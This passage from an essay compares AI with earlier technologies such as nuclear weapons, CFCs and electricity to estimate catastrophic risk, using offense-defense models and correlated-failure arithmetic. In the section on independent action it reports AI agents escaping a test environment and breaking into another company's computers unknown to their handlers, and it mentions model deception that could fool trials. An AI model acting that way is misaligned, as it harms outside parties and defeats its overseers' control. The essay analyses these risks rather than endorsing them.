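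A smaller arsenal limits the damage in an all-out war, but Scouras warns that it might make war more likely by weakening deterrence. Better communication avoids this trade-off. In a survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance of being set up.

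### Fossil fuels and CFCs

Fossil fuels did harm for much longer before people understood it. Factories began burning coal on a large scale in the late eighteenth century. The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from coal could warm the planet, but scientists began measuring the gas continuously only in 1958. Governments agreed the first climate treaty in 1992.

Warming from fossil fuels makes extreme heat and heavy rain more frequent and can damage harvests in several regions at once. Willis and colleagues consider a rise of 2°C likely and think it would be catastrophic in some regions but not globally. They put the chance of a rise above 4°C, which could be catastrophic more widely, at less than 1 per cent. Fossil fuels have also helped societies recover from shocks, because they power the ships and lorries that carry food to places where crops fail. Cleaner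 energy is reducing the danger, but slowly, because almost every industry came to depend on fossil fuels.

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of synthetic gases, for refrigerators in 1928. CFCs seemed safer than the refrigerants they replaced, which had poisoned people. In 1974, 46 years later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

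Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country eventually joined, and they have ended almost all production of the gases it covers. In 2022, scientists reporting to the United Nations expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The treaty had unusual advantages, since few companies made CFCs, substitutes were affordable, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

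The world was also lucky that manufacturers had built their products around chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that if they had used bromine, severe ozone loss would have spread worldwide during the 1970s, before anyone was ready for it.

### Genetic engineering

Scientists raised concerns about genetic engineering before it was known to have caused any harm. In 1974, soon after researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some of these experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments, with stricter containment for those judged more hazardous. The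 American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience accumulated.

Half a century later, there is no confirmed case of an engineered organism causing an epidemic, although scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. This could mean that containment worked or that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The lack of harm after the rules were relaxed favours the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

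The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that engineered pathogens to resist antibiotics, despite having signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Genetic engineering has therefore raised the possible severity of a deliberate epidemic, though nobody has measured by how much. It has also improved the response to epidemics. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

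### Electricity and the internet

Electricity made societies safer by pumping clean water, keeping vaccines cold and carrying warnings, but societies also came to depend on it. A huge solar storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph lines and little else, because little else used electricity. A weaker storm in 1989 cut power to about 6 million people in Quebec for around nine hours. Solar storms could now do far more damage, even though the storms themselves had not grown stronger.

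Large blackouts have so far been short. In 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, after a software fault left operators without alarms. In 2012 more than 600 million people in India lost power. Both times, engineers restored most of the supply within about two days. After a blackout in 1965, American utilities set up a council that wrote reliability standards, and after the 2003 blackout Congress made such standards compulsory.

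The worst case is much less certain. Scouras writes that an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion might cause anything from minor disturbances to the complete collapse of the grid, and that American laboratories have had limited success in modelling how power, water, finance and transport depend on one another.

The internet also brought protection and dependence. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then connected, and the American government funded an emergency response centre within weeks. In 2020 the internet let scientists share the COVID-19 genome worldwide and let many offices work through lockdowns. More people could keep working during an epidemic than ever before, but only while the network stayed up.

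### Vaccines, sanitation and modern farming

The clearest cases of technology lowering risk come from public health. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide vaccination campaign ended natural infections in 1977. Clean water and sewers reduced cholera and typhoid, and they protected people even from germs that doctors had not yet identified.

Farming has changed almost as much. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. No famine since has killed nearly as many, although the world's population has grown from about 3 billion to 8 billion. Trade, relief and better government explain part of the improvement, as do fertiliser and high-yielding crops. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

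These technologies have also added some dangers. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop because most of the plants shared an inherited weakness, though farmers soon switched to other seed. The last known smallpox death, in 1978, followed an escape from a British laboratory. Crowding, travel and the destruction of wild habitats give new diseases more chances to spread. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, while medical advances could make them less severe.

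| Technology | Frequency of shocks | Severity | Capacity to recover | Time to discover the harm | What reduced the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Added nuclear war; may have prevented other wars | Far higher | Much lower after a large war | Blast known at once; wider effects took 17 to 38 years | Treaties, caution in crises and perhaps deterrence |
| Fossil fuels | More extreme weather | Rising with temperature | Higher, through transport and cheap energy | Over a century | Cleaner energy, still incomplete |
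| CFCs | Added ozone loss | Potentially worldwide | Little change | 46 years | Montreal Protocol |
| Genetic engineering | No confirmed epidemic | Higher in principle | Higher, through faster vaccines | Alarm came within about two years; full danger still unknown | Containment and the ban on biological weapons |
| Electricity and the internet | Added blackouts and cyber attacks | Usually modest; worst case unknown | Higher while they work, lower in a long outage | Decades | Reliability standards, backups and response teams |
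| Vaccines, sanitation and farming | Fewer famines and old epidemics; more openings for new diseases | Lower | Higher | Side effects took decades | Disease monitoring and more varied crops |

### Whether technology has raised or lowered the risk

Technology has reduced deaths from frequent disasters while adding rarer and potentially larger ones. Its net effect on background risk is harder to judge than either trend. The Black Death of the fourteenth century probably killed more than a tenth of humanity. One such plague in a thousand years is about 0.1 per cent a year, though a rate based on a single event is very rough. If medicine and sanitation have removed most of that risk, they may have lowered background risk by about as much as nuclear weapons raised it, going by the tournament's figure of 0.05 to 0.11 per cent.

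The evidence on permanent losses is no clearer. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe over the next century at around 0.01 per cent, and cites estimates as high as 1 per cent. The lower figure is about 0.0001 per cent a year, about a twelfth of the likely ceiling of 0.0012 per cent a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for natural extinction. The higher figure is about eight times that ceiling. The recent trend is clearer. Willis and colleagues attribute the overall rise in risk to human activity, which is increasing the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, while the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes are steady or falling.

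There is even less evidence about general-purpose technologies, those that people use throughout the economy. Fossil-fuel engines have probably raised the risk, and the net effect of electricity and the internet is unknown. The largest clear increase came from nuclear weapons, which have a single purpose. But nobody could have built them without an industrial economy, and enriching uranium took enormous amounts of electricity. A general-purpose technology may therefore do most of its damage through the narrower inventions it makes possible.

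Six cases give only a weak estimate of the base rate, the share of past technologies that raised the background risk. Suppose historians agreed that three of the six in the table had done so. If we start by treating every possible share as equally likely, a standard statistical calculation would put the true share between 23 and 77 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and randomly chosen. They are not independent, since modern farming runs on fossil fuels, and all six were chosen because they are famous. CFCs looked harmless for 46 years, so the verdict on newer technologies could still change. The record also can't include a technology that wiped out everyone who could have studied it.

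The number of technologies that raised the risk matters less than the size of their effects. If nine inventions each cut the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points and a tenth raises it by 0.2 points, the yearly risk rises by 0.11 points overall, even though nine of the ten made the world safer.

### Nuclear weapons or electricity as AI's nearest relative

The record is uneven, so an estimate for AI depends heavily on which past technology AI most resembles. The illustrative background risk is 0.20 per cent a year. If AI adds as much risk as the tournament forecasts imply for nuclear weapons, the total rises to between 0.25 and 0.31 per cent, or 1.25 to 1.55 times the baseline. If AI is more like electricity, with large effects in both directions that nearly cancel, the total might be between 0.19 and 0.21 per cent. Someone who finds the two comparisons equally convincing would expect about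 0.24 per cent, with practically all of the increase coming from the nuclear comparison.

AI resembles both electricity and nuclear technology in some ways, but neither comparison fits well. It is closer to electricity in how widely people use it and how much they may come to depend on it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody uses them for everyday work. But rival governments want AI for military advantage, as they do nuclear technology, and it might help people make weapons.

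It is more useful to compare AI with earlier technologies one mechanism at a time, because an analyst can then revise the estimate for one mechanism without deciding what AI as a whole resembles. Electricity is the best guide to what happens when essential services depend on a shared system, and genetic engineering is the best guide to how dangerous biological skills spread. Nuclear weapons show how rival states behave when each fears falling behind, and CFCs show how long a harmful side effect can go unnoticed.

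## Reasons to expect AI to be worse or better than earlier technologies

Nuclear weapons and the internet are useful benchmarks for AI. Nuclear weapons added the largest clear danger of any technology on record, and the internet was the last general-purpose technology to spread worldwide before AI.

### Many hazards, many users and new weapons

Nuclear weapons added one kind of shock, but AI could affect almost every kind, because the same system can help write malicious code, plan experiments on viruses, steer drones and advise generals. The internet also affects many hazards, but mainly by giving information to people who still have to do the work themselves.

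*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes an argument from this breadth called "large impacts". The argument is that AI will have very large effects on society, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. The paper's counterargument is that electricity also has enormous effects, yet nobody treats power companies as a threat to human survival. This defeats the argument in its simple form. Its defenders have to name the hazards and show that AI makes each one worse. They can then add that the harms compound, since a government fighting an epidemic and a wave of cyber attacks at once has fewer people to spare for either.

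Leading AI models are expensive to train, but running another copy costs little, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best. They also point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. The internet had none either, and by 1995 an American senator was trying to ban bomb-making instructions from it. But someone still has to carry out such instructions, and AI can do some of that work.

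AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes an argument based on this difference. Large projects have always needed many workers, which hinders anyone planning mass murder, because most people would refuse to help and some would try to stop it. If AI can do the work, very few people need to agree. Kapoor and Narayanan object that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people learn only by doing. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots alone will cause a wave of epidemics, though it will weaken if laboratories automate more of their work. The objection applies less to cyber attacks, because an attacker can do nearly all the work on a computer.

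The catastrophic-tools argument, illustrated earlier by the example of Szilard, extends the worry to weapons that nobody has invented yet. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* separates several versions. AI could bring dangerous inventions forward, leaving less time to prepare for each. It could produce something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", with no matching defence. It could also cause more accidents by making powerful technologies common. AI might speed up the thinking itself in every field, whereas nuclear physics led to one family of weapons and the internet has sped up research mostly by helping scientists share results.

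AI Impacts lists the objection that more thinking should also speed up countermeasures. Whether it does depends on what has to happen after a countermeasure is invented. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and AI can shorten only some of those steps. The objection is therefore stronger for software than for disease. Grace and Young add that developing a dangerous technology does not make its use highly likely, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon. The second point matters less here, because a far less powerful weapon could cause a civilisational catastrophe.

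### Poor understanding, independent action and racing

Physicists understood how an atomic bomb would work before they built one, though they later misjudged the yield of the Castle Bravo test. Engineers wrote the rules of the internet by hand. Developers of modern AI instead adjust a system repeatedly until it behaves as they want, without knowing exactly how it does so. Grace and Young call this the "powerful black boxes" argument. They object that people have often relied on things they didn't understand, including many biological products, and that unexpected behaviour need not be large enough to threaten humanity.

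Medicine deals with poor understanding by testing drugs on patients before selling them. Testing has been less reliable for AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, and it does show that caution, but it also shows that a product can pass its tests for the wrong reason.

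AI can also act in ways that nobody asked for. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, whereas a warhead does not choose its target and the Morris worm of 1988 followed a fixed program. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly secure test environment and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) notes that the agents' handlers did not know about it.

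Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system with poor judgement would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view because it happened during testing, before any customer had to decide whether to trust the system. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that leading models have shown some deception, which could let a badly behaved system pass its trials, though they expect AI to help detect it. The attack is evidence that AI can cause shocks without being instructed to, but much weaker evidence that it can cause catastrophes, since the damage was limited and people contained the attack.

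Competition may push developers to take such risks. The superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that there was no similar race in nuclear power. Accidents mostly harmed the country that had them, and the public turned against the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to avoid reckless uses of AI for the same reason, and they see the rivalry between America and China as a race to develop models rather than to use them carelessly. The internet is a less reassuring example. TikTok's success pushed other social media companies to rely more on automated recommendations, and regulators responded slowly because the harm was hard to trace to any one product.

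Grace and Young note that nobody knows which way AI will push the world's many competitive situations. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with nuclear power is persuasive for products whose failures hurt the buyer or the buyer's country. But they exclude military AI from the comparison, and epidemics and wars harm countries other than the one that took the risk.

### Defence, wealth, agreements and an end to standing risks

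AI's breadth gives it more defensive uses than a nuclear warhead, which can deter an attack but can't treat the wounded or shoot down a spy drone. The same abilities that help attackers can also find software flaws, screen orders for dangerous DNA, design vaccines and detect outbreaks early. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws.

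The history of the internet partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools because they have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites during this change.

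The main difficulty is that defensive research can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, and cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Developers can reduce the problem by giving defenders early access to new models. This helps only the defenders who use it, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the organisations with weak defences.

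AI could also make societies richer, and so better able to afford spare generators, food stocks and hospital beds. The internet created a great deal of wealth, whereas nuclear weapons mostly consumed it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people spend more on safety as they grow richer, but real governments may not. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record of American policy on resilience underwhelming, and companies may use AI to cut their spare capacity. Countries that could afford sewers and vaccination did eventually pay for them, which gives some grounds for optimism, but it took generations. If AI's economic benefits arrive over decades and attackers can use it now, the protection will come after much of the danger.

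Arms control might improve sooner with AI, which could examine far more satellite images and sensor readings than human inspectors can. AI might also let a country prove that it is complying with a treaty without revealing secrets. An AI inspector that both governments had checked could visit a site, report only whether it broke the treaty, and delete everything else. Nuclear treaties have relied on large objects that inspectors can count, but governments have never agreed on a comparable system for cyber weapons, which exist as code.

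Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, which is hard when nobody fully understands how such systems work. Better surveillance could also expose the hidden missiles and submarines on which deterrence depends, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned. Governments could start with tasks that people can check, such as counting launchers in photographs, but the benefit would be smaller.

The largest possible benefit would come from a highly capable AI that people could control. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have both argued that such a system might end several existing risks. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that it could help remove the dangers from asteroids, natural epidemics and other new technologies, while those technologies would do little to make superintelligence safe. Neither nuclear weapons nor the internet offered a similar benefit, although a nuclear explosion might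 deflect an asteroid.

If AI reduced other risks, developing it would mean accepting a one-off risk in return for a lower yearly one. Suppose background risk is 0.2 per cent a year, and a well-controlled AI would cut it to 0.05 per cent. The risk over a century would fall from 18.1 to 4.9 per cent, so a one-off risk of up to about 14 per cent during the transition would leave the century's total no higher than 18.1 per cent. This comparison treats the two kinds of catastrophe as equally bad, but an AI takeover might be worse because humanity might never recover from it. The argument is a strong reason to value a safe transition, but it assumes that AI can be controlled, which is the hardest part of the problem, so it is not evidence that the transition will be safe. It also leaves largely open who would control the AI.

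### When better tools help attackers and when they help defenders

Several of these disputes depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the answer can change with the amount invested, even if both sides always invest equally.

One of their cases concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds one per unit of effort, at random and independently of the other. An attacker who spends A units finds A flaws. A defender who spends D units finds and repairs D of the N flaws, so each of the attacker's discoveries has a chance of (N − D)/N of still being open. The expected number of usable flaws, as long as neither side spends more than N units, is:

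A × (N − D)/N

For a program with ten flaws, equal effort gives these results.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into searching for flaws, attackers gain at first because the two sides rarely find the same ones. With enough effort, defenders repair so many flaws that few remain to exploit. An AI tool that makes everyone's search more productive works like extra effort, so it would favour attackers at first and defenders once it became good enough.

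Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, so extending it along the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France's defence would plausibly have done better.

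Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern. A defender who fully covers a weak point must be able to hold it. Enough investment must cover every weak point, while a smaller investment leaves gaps. And an attack must succeed if and only if it gets through somewhere. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if there were enough of them to block every path. If each missile met one interceptor with a 90% chance of stopping it, and every missile that got through hit its target, ten missiles would score one hit on average and 1,000 would score 100, so more investment on both sides would help only the attacker.

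Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later research. Biology may be closer to missiles than to software because, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for poisons designed with a weaker one. If so, ensuring that only responsible groups have the best AI would not be enough to protect people from such attacks.

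The software model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders repair every flaw they find. In practice, programmers keep writing code, increasingly with AI, so defenders can win only if they find most flaws faster than new ones arrive. Many organisations also install repairs late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in security, notes that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, giving attackers more capacity should lead to more attacks for now. However, AI tools may tend to find the same flaws as one another. That would favour defenders at every level of effort, because an attacker cannot use a flaw that the defender has already repaired.

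Speed could matter as much as effort. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a system with several layers of defence and finds that the chance of a breach is very sensitive to how fast defenders detect intruders compared with how fast intruders get through. AI could speed up either side. Defenders can also slow attackers down by requiring human approval or locking accounts, and attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

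Both *AI in Cyber Conflict* and a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, forecast that attackers will benefit first and defenders later. Risk would then rise temporarily, as in the illustrative path with ten bad years, but the forecast covers only cyber conflict. Even there, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether there is a single balance, because a change that makes attacks easier may not make them more damaging or more tempting. An estimate for AI as a whole therefore has to combine different balances for different hazards.

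### How fast AI spreads

Another reason for concern is that AI may change faster than institutions can adapt. Governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. Legislators also had decades to respond to the internet, though they often used that time badly. AI Impacts lists the argument that rapid change leaves people less time to notice problems, respond and negotiate. Critics of this argument answer that AI can also help people act faster. It can help them read evidence and draft laws, but elections, court cases and clinical trials still take time.

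Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the change will be that fast. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them, and they argue that adoption takes decades however quickly new methods are invented. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. One study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20 per cent within three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and trying a personal computer had cost far more.

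The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites studies in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In another survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The paper also considers three users far more important than the rest: governments, armed forces, and AI companies, which can use AI to improve AI. The surveys show that people can adopt AI without waiting for their employers, but they don't measure how much a diagnosis or a policy depends on it.

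Later evidence supports both sides. According to *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 per cent two years earlier, whereas the internet took about five years to reach a similar level. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found gradual uptake and modest effects on employment and productivity.

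*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed. It cites a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20 per cent faster. The tools date from 2025 or earlier, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it still gives good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity.

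By 2026 some critics accepted part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The journalist Derek Thompson examined whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them about slow effects on jobs, given average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent, but is much more worried about cyber attacks and biological weapons. They concede his important point that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

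Slow adoption therefore reduces some dangers more than others. A society becomes dependent on AI only when hospitals, banks and power companies build it into their work, so slow adoption gives them time to prepare, though it also delays many of the benefits. It does little to limit misuse, which needs only a few capable people. The more relevant delay for misuse is the gap between the best models and those the public can use, which is at most a few months, far less time than most regulators need. However, attackers do not always adopt AI quickly. *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a meeting where participants broadly agreed that cyber attackers' adoption of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", since older methods still worked.

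### Observations that would refute each reason

None of these reasons is immune to evidence. The table gives an observation that would count heavily against each.

| Reason | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Worse:** AI touches many hazards | After years of wide use, researchers find serious added harm in only one or two fields |
| AI is cheap to copy | Capable models stay free to download for years, but no more people attempt serious attacks |
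| AI speeds up dangerous inventions | Research speeds up, and countermeasures regularly reach users before the weapons do |
| People understand AI poorly | Developers can reliably predict how a new model will fail in use |
| AI acts without instruction | Agents with wide permissions work for years without a serious unordered incident |
| Developers race | Leading companies and states repeatedly accept long safety delays, and their rivals do too |
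| AI outruns institutions | Regulators and users fix most problems before a new application becomes widespread |
| **Better:** AI serves defence | Successful attacks keep rising after most defenders have the same tools |
| Wealth buys resilience | Output grows, but spare capacity and health protection do not |
| AI helps verify agreements | Governments have good AI monitoring and still miss major violations |
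| Controlled AI ends standing risks | Highly capable systems stay under control, but the dangers of war and disease do not fall |

Most of these observations would take years to collect. The one about standing risks would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build such systems.

### Direction without size

AI Impacts raises the strongest general objection to its own catalogue of arguments when it notes that the lone-actor argument "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength", and that the argument about rapid change would justify concern about many kinds of technology.

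Showing that AI makes more people capable of making a catastrophic pathogen doesn't show how much risk it adds, because that also depends on how many of them try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people could make one, AI raises the number to 100,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If one capable person in 10 million tries in a given year, AI raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, nearly half the illustrative background risk of 0.2 per cent. If only one in a billion tries, AI adds 0.0009 points, which would be undetectable. Experiments can help to estimate how many people AI makes capable, but not how many want to kill millions.

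The same objection applies to the reasons for optimism. It is much easier to predict that AI will improve vaccines than to say whether it will reduce deaths in the next severe epidemic by 5 per cent or 80 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no suitable class of past events or precise model from which to derive them. This is a good reason to reject a confident figure, but their own preference for relying on resilience also depends on judgements about how large the dangers are.

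Some of the reasons to expect AI to be worse than earlier technologies apply to any powerful technology. Large effects, competition and rapid change are common to many inventions, and people used medicines for centuries without understanding them. But AI has two features with no close precedent. It can do skilled work for whoever asks, and it can take harmful steps that nobody ordered. An argument that AI is worse should rest mainly on these two features.

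### Higher risk or a wider range of outcomes

There are reasons to expect AI to be worse than earlier technologies and reasons to expect it to be better. This could mean that AI makes the future more uncertain but no more dangerous on average, depending on what is uncertain.

AI could lower or raise the yearly background risk to civilisation. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that AI halves a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and a one in ten chance that it raises the risk to 1.1 per cent. AI would then probably make the world safer, yet the expected risk in any one year would still be 0.2 per cent. A small chance of a large rise can offset a likely fall because the risk can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points but can rise by much more.

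Over long periods, uncertainty about the yearly risk makes the total risk lower than the average yearly risk would suggest. A certain risk of 0.2 per cent a year gives a total risk of 33.0 per cent over 200 years. An even chance of either no risk or 0.4 per cent a year has the same yearly average but gives a total of only 27.6 per cent, because a world that has eliminated its risks stays safe for all 200 years. So if AI might end the standing risks, the gamble looks better over a long period than over a single year.

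AI might instead make years more variable, with larger advances and larger setbacks, which would raise background risk even if the average year were no worse. Suppose, as a simplification, that a society's fortunes each year follow a bell curve, and that it collapses in any year that falls three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) below average. The chance of collapse is then 0.13 per cent a year. If AI makes the swings 20 per cent larger, the chance rises to 0.62 per cent. The larger advances don't offset this, because an exceptionally good year can't make up for a collapse. To bring the chance back to 0.13 per cent, AI would also have to improve the average year by 0.6 of the original standard deviation.

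Easy copying and faster invention are reasons to expect AI's effects to vary more, for better or worse, while wealth and better medicine are reasons to expect better outcomes on average. Without estimates of how large these effects are, a wider range of outcomes seems likely, but there are only weak grounds for thinking the expected risk is higher. Those grounds are stronger in biology, where attackers may already have the advantage and countermeasures take time to reach people, than in software, where defenders can use the same tools on their own systems and distribute repairs quickly.

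## How to test whether reliance on AI makes essential systems fail together

Electricity, payments and hospitals can all stop in the same week if they depend on the same thing and it fails, even if each is well run. This is called correlated failure. AI could make it more common because many organisations rent their AI from the same few companies. In the formula for the hazard rate, this would mainly raise the chance that a shock grows into a catastrophe, because fewer services would be working to help with the recovery.

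### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that harmless inventions can make collapse likely by accumulating. In terms of Bostrom's urn, a civilisation could collapse after drawing only white and grey balls. New technologies tend to depend on earlier ones, so more things must keep working. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost either. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers that control its irrigation. If the servers stop, the neighbours' irrigation may stop too.

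Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, civilisation will become more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Any constant yearly risk also makes collapse certain eventually, so his distinctive claim is that fragility keeps growing. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* gives a weaker version, in which collapse is not inevitable but may deserve as much concern as extinction, partly because rebuilding an advanced society would be very difficult.

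Manheim makes three assumptions about technology and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. He adds three conditions for failures to end in collapse.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| **Assumption:** in at least one critical system, new technology keeps favouring efficiency over robustness | New technology makes every critical system sturdier |
| **Assumption:** growth leaves no surplus for safety | Resources become so plentiful that spare capacity is easy to afford |
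| **Assumption:** weaknesses are hard to see | Engineers can predict most failures and prepare for each one |
| **Condition:** there is no way back to simpler systems | Operators can return to older methods, and do so in real outages |
| **Condition:** failures are rare enough for complexity to build up | Small failures lead to repairs before people build more on top |
| **Condition:** failures set off chain reactions or share a cause | Failures usually stay within one service and rarely coincide |

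### How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose a service needs every one of its parts, and part i has a chance Fᵢ of failing in a given year. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the service fails is:

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the chances that each part keeps working. With twenty parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the service fails 18.2 per cent of the time.

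If each part has a backup that fails independently of it, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand, and the risk to the service falls to 0.2 per cent. A backup that runs the same software or uses the same supplier reduces the risk much less.

| Share of failures that have a common cause with the backup | Chance that the service fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| One in ten | 2.1% |
| Half | 9.6% |
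| All | 18.2% |

An engineer who counts backups without checking what they share could therefore underestimate the risk tenfold.

Shared causes also change how many services fail at once. Suppose twenty towns run separate water systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. A town that loses its supply can get tankers from its neighbours. If all twenty instead depend on one control service that fails with the same probability, the average number of failures stays the same, but all twenty towns lose water together, about once a century, and no neighbour has any to spare. Average reliability would not change, so a test has to record how many systems fail at the same time.

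Shared causes can be hard to spot. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory. Rivals can also share a weakness without sharing a supplier. The Spectre security flaws affected processors from competing companies because they all used the same technique to predict which instructions would come next.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

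Competing AI models may resemble those processors, since their developers use similar methods and training text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but they will be more likely to make the same ones.

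Such agreement makes second opinions less valuable. For n answers whose errors have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models on estimation problems, which makes thirty answers about as informative as 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, whereas the correlation among people is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. One of the models was GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so the exact figure may be out of date.

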